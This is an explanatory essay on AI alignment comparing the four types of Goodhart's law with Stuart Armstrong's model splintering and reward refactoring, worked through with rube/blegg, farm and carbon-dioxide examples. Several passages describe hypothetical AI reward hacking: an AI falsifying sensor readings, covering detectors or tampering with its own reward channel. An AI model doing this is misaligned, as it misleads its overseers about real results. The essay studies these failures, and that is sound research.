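# Model Splintering and the Four Types of Goodhart's Law

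## Two accounts of how a proxy fails

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to lose its connection with what it measures once someone uses it as a target. Model splintering, a later idea from AI safety research, describes how concepts that made sense in one picture of the world can break down when that picture changes, along with any goal stated in those concepts. In both cases, an instruction stops representing what people wanted. Writers on AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act on human intentions, use both ideas, sometimes for the same examples, and it isn't obvious whether they describe one kind of failure or several.

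Charles Goodhart, an economist writing about British monetary policy in 1975, observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people put pressure on it "for control purposes". Two similar ideas are Campbell's law, that people corrupt social indicators once decisions depend on them, and the Lucas critique, which concerns economic relationships that economists estimate under one policy and then rely on under another. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, grant that Campbell arguably preceded Goodhart. They also acknowledge that their categories do not match what the original sources discussed, since nobody had stated any of these laws formally. In AI safety, the name "Goodhart's law" therefore covers much more than monetary policy.

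### Proxy, target and the four types

The EA Forum entry on Goodhart's law has a simple case. A university promotes researchers by the number of papers they publish, and some researchers respond by putting flawed work in poor journals, or by cutting one paper into three. The number of papers is the proxy, U, the measurable quantity that the university optimises in place of what it wants. What it wants is good research. That is the target, V, and the university relies on U to track it. (Manheim and Garrabrant write G for the goal and M for the metric. U and V are better here because M will have to stand for a world model.)

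In their formal set-up, a regulator (whoever does the optimising) faces a system with a set of possible states. Each state s has a true value V(s) and a proxy value U(s). The regulator doesn't know enough to act on V directly, so it picks a threshold c and permits only states where U(s) ≥ c. The higher the threshold, the harder the regulator is optimising. A Goodhart effect occurs when this optimisation causes the statistical relation between U and V to collapse.

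Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had proposed in a post of 30 December 2017 that the collapse can come about through at least four mechanisms. The paper with David Manheim keeps his list:

- Regressional Goodhart: selecting on U also selects for the error between U and V.
- Extremal Goodhart: selecting on U leads to states where its observed relation to V no longer holds.
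- Causal Goodhart: intervening on the system breaks a relation between U and V that held while nobody intervened.
- Adversarial Goodhart: another agent, with different goals, causes U to fail.

MIRI's announcement of the paper, *New paper*, illustrates all four types with basketball. In the regressional case, height correlates with basketball ability and helps to produce it, yet the best player in the example is only 6'3", and a random seven-footer in his twenties would probably not be as good. The extremal case is Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8'11", who needed leg braces to walk and had little feeling in his legs and feet. At his height, the usual relation between height and ability no longer held. In the causal case, height becomes the goal, and someone who wants to be taller takes up basketball after noticing that tall people are good at it. In the adversarial case, an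 aspiring professional lies about his height.

Manheim and Garrabrant also divide the types by what the regulator does. A regulator selects when it chooses among existing states by their proxy value, and intervenes when it changes a state to alter that value. If the proxy is height, a coach selects by picking the tallest applicants and intervenes by giving applicants thick-soled shoes. Selection pressure alone can cause regressional and extremal failures. Causal failures require an intervention because they depend on which variables the regulator changes.

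Adversarial Goodhart fits this division less well. The other agent does its damage by selecting or by intervening, so an adversarial failure always works through one of the other three mechanisms too, and differs only in who causes it. Replying to the critical post *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, Manheim conceded that this type is less clear than the others and needs further work, and pointed out that the paper had already said so. Manheim and Garrabrant expect the four types to occur together, and separate them because each is easier to understand alone.

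### Concepts that splinter

Stuart Armstrong, formerly a senior researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, approached the problem through concepts. He introduced model splintering in a long post with a mathematical companion, dated 27 August 2020 in the links under a later piece, *Generalised models as a category*. In his guide to the series, *concept extrapolation key posts*, he says the original post shows that splintering is a problem with almost all alignment methods. That is a broad claim, and comparing splintering with Goodhart's law is useful partly because it tests how much of the claim holds.

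In episode 18 of the podcast AXRP (2022), Armstrong explained splintering to Daniel Filan as the breakdown of the features or concepts on which someone has built a goal. His examples there come mostly from physics. The concept of energy after relativity is not quite the same as the one before it, though it plainly continues the earlier one. Sometimes an old concept has one successor and sometimes it has several. The idea behind "It feels hot today" led both to the physicist's concept of temperature and to the neuroscience of how people sense heat. Armstrong puts all such changes on one continuum. At one end, a car is repainted and is still a car. At the other, the whole inventory of what exists changes, and it may be unclear what an old concept should now refer to.

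*Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023), a short primer co-written by Armstrong, gives a more practical example. Before the twentieth century, people could define death as the stopping of the heart, because this was easy to check and reliably came with permanent unresponsiveness and the decay of the brain. Then surgeons learned to transplant hearts, and a patient whose heart had stopped could soon recover. A police AI trained on the old definition would arrest transplant surgeons. Doctors switched to defining death as brain death, and they will have to change the definition again if someone learns to rebuild brains.

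Franklin and colleagues give a general reason for this. They hold that a human concept outside mathematics labels a collection of correlated features, with no single essence behind it, so the label works as long as the features occur together. Armstrong's *reward splintering for AI design* treats happiness this way, as a bundle that includes smiling, a sense of well-being, and the feeling that comes with success, safety, or luck. Someone who has only encountered these features together has never had to decide which of them the word "happiness" refers to.

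In 2022, Armstrong and his co-author Rebecca Gorman distinguished four terms that they had previously conflated. They define a world model as, roughly, a set of features plus expectations about how those features relate to each other (Armstrong's formal version is a triple, {F, E, Q}). A reward function is the rule that scores outcomes for an AI.

- Model splintering: features or concepts that are valid in one world model break down on the move to another.
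- Value splintering, or reward splintering: a reward function, or a goal or preference, becomes invalid because of model splintering.
- Concept extrapolation: someone, or some AI, extends a concept or feature from one world model to another.
- Value extrapolation: the same, where the concept is itself a value, a goal or a reward function.

Splintering is the failure that extrapolation is meant to repair. A concept can splinter without the AI's reward failing, since the reward may not depend on that concept.

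Reward splintering can start with a change in the environment, as with the surgeons, or a change in the AI's own abilities. In the AXRP interview, Armstrong gives a toy example of the second kind, in which an AI's reward depends on telling images of smiling people from images of people who are not smiling. Every smiling image has the word "happy" written on it and every other image has "sad". Expression and caption always match, so the AI has no reason to distinguish them. Then the AI becomes able to change the captions. It can now label an unsmiling face "happy", and the original reward doesn't determine how to score that image. Armstrong thinks one can describe the change in the AI equally well as new knowledge or as new power.

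That case is imaginary, but Franklin and colleagues also cite one from medical imaging. A classifier that seemed to detect pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, was actually detecting chest drains. Chest drains are used to treat collapsed lungs, so the classifier was mostly recognising patients whom doctors had already diagnosed. The case shows that one feature can stand in for a correlated one unnoticed in a working system, but not that the AI's world model changed, which the splintering account requires and the Goodhart account does not.

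### One reward, four ways to fail

Armstrong and Gorman illustrate value splintering with carbon dioxide. People want less of it in the atmosphere, so they reward an AI for low readings from detectors spread over the Earth's surface. A low reading ordinarily means a low concentration, but this no longer holds if the AI hacks its own reward signal. In Franklin and colleagues' version, the AI generates false readings or interferes with the sensors.

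The example needs a little more detail before it can be compared with Goodhart's law. Let the proxy U be the average detector reading with its sign reversed, so that a higher U means less measured carbon dioxide. Let the target V be a climate in which people, and the plants and animals they depend on, can live well. The detectors are supposed to measure the actual concentration in the air, and a lower concentration is supposed to make for a better climate. If either link fails, the proxy can stop tracking the target. The four variants below build on this example, one for each Goodhart type, and only the tampering variant is close to anything Armstrong and Gorman describe.

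Suppose first that the detectors are noisy. The AI tries many plans for cutting emissions and keeps the one with the lowest readings. That plan's success is partly real and partly luck, because the detectors happened to err on the low side while it was running. Carbon dioxide levels are therefore probably a bit higher than the readings suggest. This is an example of regressional Goodhart, since the gap arises even though the meaning of "low carbon dioxide" hasn't changed and nobody has tampered with the detectors.

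If the AI has perfect detectors and a much stronger set of plans, extremal Goodhart becomes possible. The AI picks the plan with the lowest reading, which removes so much carbon dioxide that plants can no longer photosynthesise and die. The readings are correct, but the relation between concentration and climate, which held over the range people had observed, does not hold far below it. This variant depends on V being a liveable climate. If people wanted only a low concentration, the dead plants would not count as a failure of the proxy. Removing gas from the air is an action on the world, but the AI is still selecting among plans, and the chosen plan lowers the readings by changing the air, as the AI's designers intended.

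In the causal variant, the AI instead fits a filter over each detector's inlet or rewrites the detector's software, so the readings fall but the air doesn't change. Manheim and Garrabrant call this kind of intervention metric manipulation.

The adversarial variant needs a second party. A polluting firm knows where the detectors stand and would rather not pay for cleaner production, so it moves its emissions to places where there are none. The AI sees the readings improve and credits its own policy. (Carbon dioxide mixes through the atmosphere in time, so this works only if the detectors mainly pick up local emissions. The example has to assume that they do.)

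Extremal Goodhart and reward splintering seem to be distinct, although the dead plants make them look the same, since a reward that worked well over the familiar range stopped working outside it. A Goodhart effect requires that optimisation cause the failure, while reward splintering requires a change of world model, and neither condition obviously implies the other. The old definition of death broke down without optimisation, since nobody was trying to maximise or minimise a count of stopped hearts. An AI that understood photosynthesis from the beginning could kill the plants without revising its world model.

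It is also unclear whether the other three types fall outside the splintering account. Franklin and colleagues list Goodhart's law among the problems to which concept extrapolation applies. They don't say which type they mean, but they explain how the law can arise by describing selection for the difference between the proxy and the goal. That is regressional Goodhart, which, judging by the noisy detectors, seems to have the least to do with concepts breaking down. They list wireheading, where an AI manipulates its own reward channel, separately from Goodhart's law, though it fits under causal Goodhart in Manheim and Garrabrant's scheme. The hacked signal is Armstrong and Gorman's own illustration of value splintering. So even before considering the formal definitions, there is some reason to doubt that extremal Goodhart is the only type that belongs in the splintering account.

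It remains to ask whether the choice of account changes what one should do. Someone who expects the carbon dioxide reward to fail could make the AI optimise the readings less hard, or could have it work out what the reward ought to mean in the new situation. If the two accounts describe the same failures in different terms, it may not matter much which one suggested the fix. If they pick out different failures, a wrong diagnosis can lead to a fix that doesn't suit the problem. An AI that reconsiders the meaning of "low carbon dioxide" whenever a detector is noisy wastes effort, while an AI that only optimises a little less hard may still alter the detectors if that is easier than changing the air.

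## How reward splintering is defined

Armstrong's definition of reward splintering assumes that people and AIs all have imperfect models of the world, which they sometimes replace with other imperfect models. He wants to know what happens to a goal when they do. He thinks AI theorists have neglected this step because they usually imagine an ideal reasoner and then try to approximate it. AIXI, for instance, is a theoretical agent that treats every possible computer program as a hypothesis about its observations. It would easily get from classical physics to quantum mechanics by shifting probability from some programs to others. But it shifts probability after every observation, so its algorithm wouldn't distinguish this shift as the one after which an old goal might stop making sense.

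Armstrong's 2020 post and its technical companion, *Model splintering formalism*, provide three things needed to study the step from one model to another directly: a format that fits almost any model, a rule for when one model improves on another, and a way to transfer a reward from the old model to the new one.

### Models and their refinements

A world model is a triple, M = {F, E, Q}. F is a set of features, such as the pressure of a gas or the momentum of a particle. The companion post allows a feature to take several values or none, since white light, for example, has several frequencies and no height.

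An environment is a combination of feature values, and E is the set of environments in which the model is at least roughly valid. For Newtonian mechanics, E contains the combinations of mass, velocity and so on at which relativistic and quantum effects make little difference. Q is a probability distribution over E. If E₁ and E₂ are sets of environments, Q(E₁ | E₂) is the probability that the actual environment is in E₁ given that it is in E₂.

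Besides making predictions, Q helps define what features mean. As sets of possible values alone, temperature and the frequency of a light are the same, since each is a positive number with a label. Temperature gets its meaning largely from its relation to pressure, volume and amount of gas, and that relation is part of Q. A reward that mentions temperature therefore depends on that relation continuing to hold.

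A second model, M* = {F*, E*, Q*}, is a refinement of M if it covers everything M covers and is better by some criterion. Formally, there is a map q from a part of E*, written E₀*, onto the whole of E, so every old environment has at least one counterpart in the new model and may have many. For example, under the ideal gas law, a litre of nitrogen and a litre of oxygen at the same temperature and pressure are one environment. Under the more accurate van der Waals equation, they are two, because the equation also includes the volume occupied by a mole of the gas's molecules. The map q ignores this molecular volume and sends both to the single old environment.

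One can then compare the two models on the questions that the old model could express:

Q₀*(E₁ | E₂) = Q*(q⁻¹(E₁) | q⁻¹(E₂))

Here q⁻¹(E₁) is the set of new environments that q maps into E₁. If Q₀* is at least as good as Q, then M* is a refinement. The companion post deliberately defines "at least as good" only loosely, as some mix of accuracy and simplicity.

Many kinds of change count as refinements. Replacing the angle with its sine in a law of refraction improves Q and leaves F and E unchanged. Adding electromagnetism to Newtonian mechanics adds features. *Model splintering formalism* also counts the move from a training environment to a wider test environment as a refinement, even if the features don't change.

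### Counting rubes

Armstrong borrows his main example from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI safety. It involves two kinds of object. Rubes are smooth red cubes that contain palladium and don't glow in the dark. Bleggs are blue, furred and egg-shaped, contain vanadium, and glow in the dark.

Suppose the first model, M, has two features, colour and texture, and Q predicts that an object is red exactly when it is smooth. The reward R counts red objects. A refined model, M₁, adds shape (cube or egg) and whether the object is dark or glows. The map q drops these two added features.

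What should become of R in the new model? A refactoring of R is a reward R* on the new features such that

R*(e*) = R(q(e*)) for every e* in E₀*

In words: take a new environment that corresponds to an old one, forget whatever the new model added, and look up the old score. R* has to give the same score. The equation puts no constraint on R* outside E₀*, where the old model didn't apply. (The companion post states the equation for all of E*, but q is only defined on E₀*, so the narrower version must be the intended one.)

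Counting red objects is a refactoring of R. Counting smooth objects is another, because the old environments always contain equal numbers of red and smooth objects. Any weighted sum of the counts of red, smooth, cubic and dark objects is also a refactoring if the weights add up to 1, even if some are negative. In Armstrong's example, which an AI might learn from a human's labels, being a cube adds 1, being smooth or dark adds ½ each, and being red subtracts 1. This gives redness the wrong sign but still scores every rube and blegg correctly.

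| Object | Count red | Count smooth | Cube + ½ smooth + ½ dark − red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rube | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Blegg | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Red, furred, dark cube | 1 | 0 | ½ |

R hasn't splintered yet. M₁ can describe a blue cube but assigns it a probability of zero, so the refactorings agree on everything that can occur. Adding features is not enough to splinter a reward, and dividing them more finely needn't do it either. If some rubes turn out to be reddish-purple and some bleggs bluish-purple, a model with four colours can count the red and reddish-purple objects together, which matches the old count exactly.

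Even the reward that gets colour backwards does no harm while Q holds. Suppose the AI sees an object in poor conditions and can tell only that it is red. Q lets the AI infer that the object is also a smooth, dark cube, so the total reward comes to 1, as it should, even though this reward subtracts a point for red.

If there are a billion rubes, a trillion bleggs and one new object that is red, dark and cubic but furred, the first reward gives a billion and one, and the second gives a billion. Both agree with R on everything in the old model, and the training data doesn't favour either one.

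### Why a refactoring has to be natural

Armstrong finds that nearly everything would splinter under a definition that only required two refactorings of a reward to disagree on something with non-zero probability. Suppose the additional object is an ordinary rube in every respect, palladium included. The reward "count every red object except that one" is a refactoring of R, because the old model didn't contain the object and so the two rewards agree wherever R applied. But it disagrees with the plain count of red objects, so by this definition R splinters when someone adds one more normal rube, or leaves the training objects where they are for a few more seconds.

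The gerrymandered count resembles Nelson Goodman's invented colour "grue", which applies to things examined before some future date if they are green and to other things if they are blue. All emeralds examined so far fit "grue" as well as "green". People reject "grue" anyway, and Armstrong wants a similar way to reject the gerrymandered count.

He therefore considers only natural refactorings. A natural refactoring approximately matches the old reward on the environments the old model covered, and it is simply defined in terms of the new features, which should themselves be simple. "Count the red objects" and "count the smooth objects" both look natural, but a count with an exception for one particular cube doesn't. The refinement M* splinters R if there are natural refactorings of R that differ by more than a small amount.

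The companion post uses a slightly different condition, under which R splinters if it has no unique natural refactoring. This includes the case where R has no natural refactoring at all. Some refactoring always exists, since one can copy the old scores onto E₀* and assign any numbers to the rest, but it may not be natural. The ether, the medium that physicists once thought carried light, may be an example of a case with no natural refactoring. On AXRP, Armstrong mentions its disappearance as a traditional case of splintering. Someone who had rewarded a machine for keeping the ether still would struggle to find a simple quantity in later physics for it to keep still instead.

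Taken literally, "unique" is too strict, because two natural refactorings that differ only in the ninth decimal place would count as splintering. It seems best to combine the two versions and say that a reward does not splinter if it has a natural refactoring and all its natural refactorings approximately agree.

Armstrong leaves "simple" and "approximately" unsettled, and describes his own definitions as full of "weaselly terms". Simplicity might mean algorithmic simplicity, roughly the length of the shortest program that computes the reward. But that length depends on which features the program can refer to. Armstrong notes that it makes a big difference whether a model contains temperature as a feature or the divergence from a standard temperature. Two AIs that make identical predictions could therefore disagree about which refactorings are natural. This matters for the design he describes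 in *reward splintering for ai design*, where the AI creates and updates the features itself and the reward is the only feature that humans assign.

The tolerance for error matters just as much. In the example with one furred cube, the two counts differ by about one part in a billion, so the reward has splintered only if the tolerance is strict. If half of the red cubes in the new environment were furred, the count of smooth ones would be about half the count of red ones, and hardly anyone would call those approximately equal. In response, Armstrong suggests measuring how natural a refactoring is and how badly a refinement splinters a reward, instead of giving a yes or no, but he doesn't choose a measure.

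Some of his historical examples are better understood as matters of degree. In middle-class Victorian England, an observer who knew that someone wore dresses in public could infer that she couldn't vote, that she couldn't own property if married, and that people expected her to run the household. By the 1960s, people in Britain could still roughly sort each other into two genders, but the sorting predicted much less. The features associated with the word "women" gradually became less correlated, and the number of reasonable ways to extend a rule about women grew, with no single moment at which the rule stopped having a clear extension.

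A reader of the 2020 post raised a different problem. Suppose the manager of a factory that sorts rubes and bleggs keeps one of each in a display case for visitors. A sorting robot should leave those two alone, but the naturalness condition is meant to exclude rewards like "sort all the rubes except the one in the case". The reader accepted naturalness as a general principle and thought that having the AI defer to humans might handle the exceptions. I think the example shows that naturalness is evidence about what people want, but can mislead when they want something irregular.

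Armstrong reworked the mathematics in 2021 using category theory, which studies structures through the maps between them. Four posts on this version follow the original one in the sequence *Generalised models*. The new version replaces q with a relation r, which can pair an environment in one model with several environments in another, or with none. In the slides *“Generalised” models*, refinement is the one-to-many case, and the same scheme covers coarse-graining, which discards detail, and Bayesian updating, which rules out environments. The main condition is that no probability is lost: for any set A of old environments, Q₀(A) ≤ Q₁(r(A)), and likewise in the other direction, wherever both probabilities exist. But according to the slides, features don't fit well into the category theory, and improvements to Q are outside it. Since naturalness depends on the features, the newer mathematics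 doesn't settle what counts as simple.

### Checking against the training model

Refactoring is transitive. If R₁ is a refactoring of R, and R₂ is a refactoring of R₁, then R₂ is a refactoring of R. Natural refactoring is not necessarily transitive, which affects how an AI should check its reward.

In one example, all red objects in the training environment are cubes and all blue ones are eggs, while in the general environment colour and shape are independent. An AI starts in training with colour as its only feature and a reward for counting red objects. It then moves to the general environment, still seeing only colour, and the natural refactoring is to keep counting red objects. When it later acquires shape as a second feature, the natural refactoring is still to count red objects, because its reward was already clearly about colour in an environment where colour and shape are independent.

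Going directly from the first model to the final one splinters the reward, although neither of the two smaller steps does. With both colour and shape available, the original training reward might have been for red objects or for cubes, and nothing in the training environment distinguishes them. The AI settled on colour before it could perceive shape, so it never noticed the ambiguity. Armstrong concludes that an AI whose reward came from training should check for splintering relative to a model of the training environment, not relative to its most recent natural refactoring.

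This version of the check can catch features that neither the AI nor its human supervisor noticed during training. Suppose the AI learns only after training that the objects have metal inside. It can work out that every rube in training contained palladium and every blegg contained vanadium. If many rubes in the wider world contain vanadium, the training reward has more than one natural extension, and the AI has found out that it is outside its training distribution.

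This requires the AI to keep some record of its training environment and to be able to redescribe that environment using its new features. A feature that never varied in training is harder to deal with, for instance if all the people in the training set, happy or sad, are human. Armstrong proposes a separate feature-preserving reward for such cases.

### Moving to a new place and changing one's mind

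The 2020 post presents splintering as a way to describe out-of-distribution behaviour, the errors a system makes on data unlike its training data. One commenter thought this conflated being outside the training distribution with revising a model. His example was a classifier for small colour pictures of cats and dogs, trained only on black cats and white dogs, which learns to classify by colour. Someone then gives it white cats, black dogs, and cats that look a bit like pandas. The classifier is now well outside its training distribution, but its features and probabilities haven't changed.

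The commenter suggested that a system causes splintering itself when it updates its model, whereas going out of distribution happens to it. Alternatively, one could say that splintering has two possible causes. He added that in many machine learning systems, including most neural networks, the set of features never changes, and only the parameters that represent Q do.

Armstrong asked why the distinction mattered, since whatever helps in one situation may help in the other. The commenter answered that it matters for prevention. To keep a system from going out of distribution, a designer might improve its environment or have it detect when the environment changes. To prevent harmful updates, the designer would change the learning system. The commenter agreed that once the damage is done, the response to both might be much the same, such as switching the agent off. Armstrong said he was mostly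 interested in what an agent could do for itself, preferably without being switched off.

The commenter seems right about prevention, but the formal definition already includes his first cause. *Model splintering formalism* counts a larger set of environments E with the same features F as a refinement, and Armstrong describes an AI that goes from training to testing as refining its model "minimally", with only the set of environments changed. The cat classifier can therefore undergo reward splintering without learning anything. Its features are pixels, which are enough to define both "black" and "cat-shaped", so a reward for labelling the training pictures correctly extends in two ways to a picture of a white cat.

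This makes "a change of world model" a weaker condition than it sounds. The classifier keeps no list of the environments in which it is valid, so an observer draws the boundary of E, first around the training pictures and then more widely. The same applies to the classifier that appeared to detect collapsed lungs but was detecting chest drains. That case did not show that the system had changed its world model, but if doctors use it on patients who have not yet had treatment, extending E is enough by itself for a refinement. The observer's choice of the first boundary therefore matters a good deal, and the formalism gives little guidance on it beyond saying that the model should be roughly valid inside.

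### What the definition leaves out

The definition of reward splintering leaves out three things that Manheim and Garrabrant rely on, the first of which is an optimiser. Nothing in Armstrong's definition corresponds to the regulator or its threshold c. The definition compares ways of scoring environments, whether or not anyone is trying to reach a high score. One furred cube among a billion rubes may be a negligible disagreement under Q. But if an AI that counts red objects can manufacture red furred cubes cheaply, it may soon fill the factory with them, making the disagreement enormous. A new model in which furred cubes are common could then describe the factory, but the definition by itself doesn't imply that an optimiser will seek out the cases on which the refactorings disagree.

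The second is a separate true target, V. Armstrong has a reward R, which takes the place of the proxy U, and several candidates to succeed it, none of which has to be the right one. For example, he says that the question of whether a being without continuity of experience could be happy has no answer at present, and that people will have to choose one, though some choices, such as counting statues of happy people, are clearly bad. Elsewhere he distinguishes preferences that people have but haven't expressed in enough detail from preferences that are themselves underdefined. More human feedback can help with the first kind, but there is no V for it to reveal when the preferences are underdefined.

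Because the definition does not include V, a reward can also be wrong from the start without splintering. If R and V already differ in the old model, a refactoring will preserve the difference.

To avoid splintering, the commenter who distinguished the two causes recommended defining an agent's reward only in terms of its sensor readings and the commands it can send to its own machinery, and keeping these features in every later model. The reward would then keep a definite meaning through any refinement. In the carbon dioxide example, it would always mean "low detector readings". But an agent with that reward could still cover the detectors, which would not improve the climate. The designers would have prevented splintering by stipulating that the correct refactoring is the one that keeps the proxy.

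The third missing item is notation for intervention. Q(E₁ | E₂) is the probability of one set of environments given another, and the expression is the same whether someone observes that E₂ holds or makes it hold. Armstrong does apply his check to wireheading, by giving the AI separate features for an object and for its detector's signal, but this adds features to F and does not change what Q means.

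Armstrong nonetheless counts Goodhart's law as a splintering problem. His slides list "Goodhart problems" alongside wireheading, low impact and "the whole friendly AI problem". According to the entry, the equivalence between the measure used and the desired behaviour splinters. The entry doesn't distinguish the four types, but it suggests a way to put both quantities into the formalism, by making the measure and the desired behaviour two features in F that Q ties closely together. A reward from the old model could then refer to either feature, and it splinters once E* includes environments in which they differ. In this model, V is only one natural refactoring among others, and nothing marks it as the one people wanted.

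## Is extremal Goodhart the same as reward splintering?

The best case for treating extremal Goodhart and reward splintering as the same comes from Armstrong's recent writing on value generalisation, an AI's ability to extend human values correctly to situations that are new to the AI and to people. In *Value generalisation Theory of Change*, a post of 31 August 2026, Armstrong (2026) claims that most AI alignment failures are value generalisation failures. In the previous post in the series, he goes through the familiar failures one by one and says that Goodhart problems arise when someone defines a proxy in one environment and makes it a target in another without extending it properly.

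That is close to the definition of extremal Goodhart. Armstrong also explains why these failures would be common. An optimising AI searches for unusual ways to score higher on its goal, and those are where a high score is most likely to differ from what people want. His formal definition of splintering doesn't include an optimiser, so this is an additional claim about how AIs behave. He had linked the two ideas before, in a post on extremal Goodhart about an AI that has to cure cancer and could use either a laser or acid. "Goodharting" also appears as a standard failure mode of generalisation in the discussion of *value generalisation 2 the missing hole in ais abilities*, another post in the recent series.

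Armstrong has given reasons to be careful with this sort of claim. In his 2020 post on splintering, he reports that he could connect the idea to almost every recent AI safety post he had read, and then warns that "cure-alls cure nothing". In the 2026 post, he says his case rests on a judgement call that it makes sense to group all these problems under one heading. He expects research to show whether the grouping is useful or the problems are unconnected.

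The grouping doesn't make extremal Goodhart identical to reward splintering, even if it is useful. By Armstrong's formal definition, a reward splinters when a refined world model offers natural refactorings of the reward that disagree with each other. If the two were identical, extremal failures and splintered rewards would always occur together. There seem to be examples of each without the other, though some depend on what counts as a reward.

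### Rules that are too simple and rules that change

Manheim and Garrabrant divide extremal Goodhart into model insufficiency and change in regime. In model insufficiency, the relation between U and V is the same everywhere, but someone has learned too simple a version of it, either because there were too few observations or because they preferred a simpler measure. In this report's notation, their formula is

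U(s) = V(s) + V′(s)

where V′(s) is the error that the simplification leaves. This error is small in the states people have observed, and selecting for high U leads to states where it is large. In machine learning, this often happens when someone fits a low-degree polynomial because the higher-order terms hardly matter in the training data.

Suppose a farmer choosing which fields to buy uses the nitrogen in the soil, U, as a proxy for the extra harvest, V. The true relation, in made-up units, is V = U − 0.05U², so the error V′ is 0.05U². The farmer has only seen fields where U is between 0 and 1, and the error there is at most 0.05. Given ordinary variation between harvests, the straight line V = U fits these fields about as well as the curve.

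| Nitrogen (U) | Extra harvest if V = U | Extra harvest if V = U − 0.05U² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.95 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.75 |
| 10 | 10 | 5 |
| 20 | 20 | 0 |

The harvest is best at a nitrogen level of 10. If the farmer trusts the line and buys the field with the most nitrogen, at 20, the farmer gets no extra harvest.

Suppose an AI has the same records and treats them as evidence about what its goal should be. Its old model covers fields from 0 to 1, and its refined model covers fields up to 20. The line and the curve are both simple and approximately match the old scores, so both are natural refactorings. At 20 they differ by 20 units, so the reward has splintered, and the AI can find this out before it buys anything. In this case, extremal Goodhart and reward splintering describe the same problem.

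They do so only because Armstrong's definition allows an approximate match. An exact refactoring would have to reproduce every old score, and with perfect records the line would already be off by 0.05 at a nitrogen level of 1. The standard of simplicity also matters. If only straight lines counted as simple, the AI would have just one natural refactoring and no sign of ambiguity, so it would plan to buy the worst field.

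Change in regime is harder to fit into the splintering account. Here the relation itself differs between regions, so someone can learn it perfectly in one region and still be wrong about the next. Manheim and Garrabrant write it as

V = U + x if U ≤ a, and V = U + y if U > a

In one of their examples, a wind gauge may read too low once the wind exceeds the speed the gauge was built for, so the relation between measured wind speed and wind damage changes at that point. In another, someone correctly learns how wind speed relates to height within the boundary layer, the lowest part of the atmosphere, but the relation changes above it.

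Suppose that V equals U in the farmer's fields up to a nitrogen level of 10, and that above that level a soil fungus takes 8 units off the harvest. Every field on record is below 10, so every record lies exactly on the line V = U. An AI looking for natural ways to extend the reward will find that line. The correct rule has a break at 10 and a drop of 8, and the AI can't infer either number from the records. To the AI, the correct rule would look much like "count every red object except that one", the sort of rule that Armstrong added the naturalness condition to exclude. So the condition excludes the correct rule, the remaining refactorings agree, and the reward doesn't splinter. If the AI then picks a field at 11 over a field at 10, it gets a harvest of 3 instead of 10.

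The AI could do better if its refined model had a feature that marked the break. If it knows that the fungus grows only in soil above a certain nitrogen level, "trust the line up to that level" is a simple rule, so the reward has more than one natural extension. An AI that knows the wind gauge's design limit has an obvious reason to doubt readings near that limit. Whether a change in regime splinters a reward therefore depends on which features the new model includes.

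Garrabrant's 2017 post suggests an objection to this. He expects patterns to break at places that are simple to describe, and the worlds in which U is very large form a simple set. A rule that breaks at extreme values of U is then less arbitrary than an exception for one particular cube, so perhaps the AI should count it as natural even without knowing about any fungus. But the break could come at any level beyond the records, and the drop could be any size. If all of these rules were natural, every reward would splinter as soon as anyone applied it outside the observed range. Armstrong introduced naturalness to solve this problem. An AI with a standard loose enough to catch every change in regime would also flag many cases where the old rule still holds.

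### Garrabrant's disc

The AI in the fungus example had a wrong belief about V, but Garrabrant's post also contains a mathematical example in which an AI can understand everything and still produce an extremal failure.

Suppose each point in a very large cloud has two values, U and V, both normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that their correlation is 0.8. Keeping only the points inside a circle of radius 5, where U² + V² < 25, removes about one point in five thousand. Someone who examines a few hundred of the remaining points will see an ordinary correlation and reasonably predict that V is about 0.8U.

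| U | V predicted by the line | Upper limit on V | Average V |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 4.9 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| 3.9 | 3.1 | 3.1 | 2.6 |
| 4.5 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| 4.8 | 3.8 | 1.4 | 1.3 |

The line V = 0.8U meets the circle where U is about 3.9. Beyond that, every point in the circle has a lower V than the line predicts. At U = 4.8, the line predicts a V of 3.8, but points inside the circle have a V below 1.4. As U approaches 5, V has to approach 0.

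Moderate selection on U works well. The average V rises until U is a little under 3.7, so picking the point with the highest U out of a few thousand will usually give a good V too. Selecting harder than that makes V worse. Losing almost all of V takes much more selection, because points with U above 4.8 are so rare that a random search would need hundreds of billions of draws, on average, to find one. An optimiser that can construct points directly could reach them much sooner.

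The circle is essential to this result. *Constructing Goodhart* describes how hard it is to build a model in which optimising a nearly correct proxy gives worse results than not optimising at all. When the proxy is the true objective plus noise, more optimisation still improves the true objective on average, under a wide variety of assumptions. Without the circle, a higher U would always come with a higher V on average, so there would be some regressional Goodhart but no extremal Goodhart. Even with the circle, the disc doesn't quite meet the standard in *Constructing Goodhart*, because extreme selection only brings V back to about 0, the average for a point picked at random. This loses the gains from moderate selection but is no worse than not optimising.

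In Armstrong's terms, the features of this world model are U and V, its environments are the points inside the circle, and Q is the distribution over them. None of these has to change. An AI told to maximise U will choose a point near U = 5 even if it knows the radius of the circle and the average V at every point. If it learned about the circle only later, Q would improve, but "U" and "V" would keep their meanings.

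A refactoring has to match the old reward at least approximately wherever the old model applied, so two candidate rewards can splinter in the new model only if they were nearly interchangeable in the old one. Goodhart's law can begin with a looser correlation. With a correlation of 0.8, the values of V at any given U in the ordinary range have a standard deviation of 0.6, so a reward for U and a reward for V already disagree about many ordinary points. V is therefore not a rival way to extend the reward for U, although Armstrong's slides seem to treat a measure and the desired behaviour that way.

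Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* (forthcoming in *Philosophy and Phenomenological Research*) gives a similar example without any statistics. In it, only happiness (x) and beauty (y) matter, and the true value V is their sum. Limited resources keep 2ˣ + 2ʸ from exceeding 20, and neither quantity can be negative. Since beauty is hard to measure, the proxy U is happiness alone.

The best possible state has about 3.32 units each of happiness and beauty, for a total of 6.64. Maximising the proxy leads to a state with 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty. If the world begins with 3 units of each, V falls from 6 to 4.25. If it begins with 2 of each, V rises from 4 to 4.25, so optimising the proxy is better than doing nothing but still far from the best possible result.

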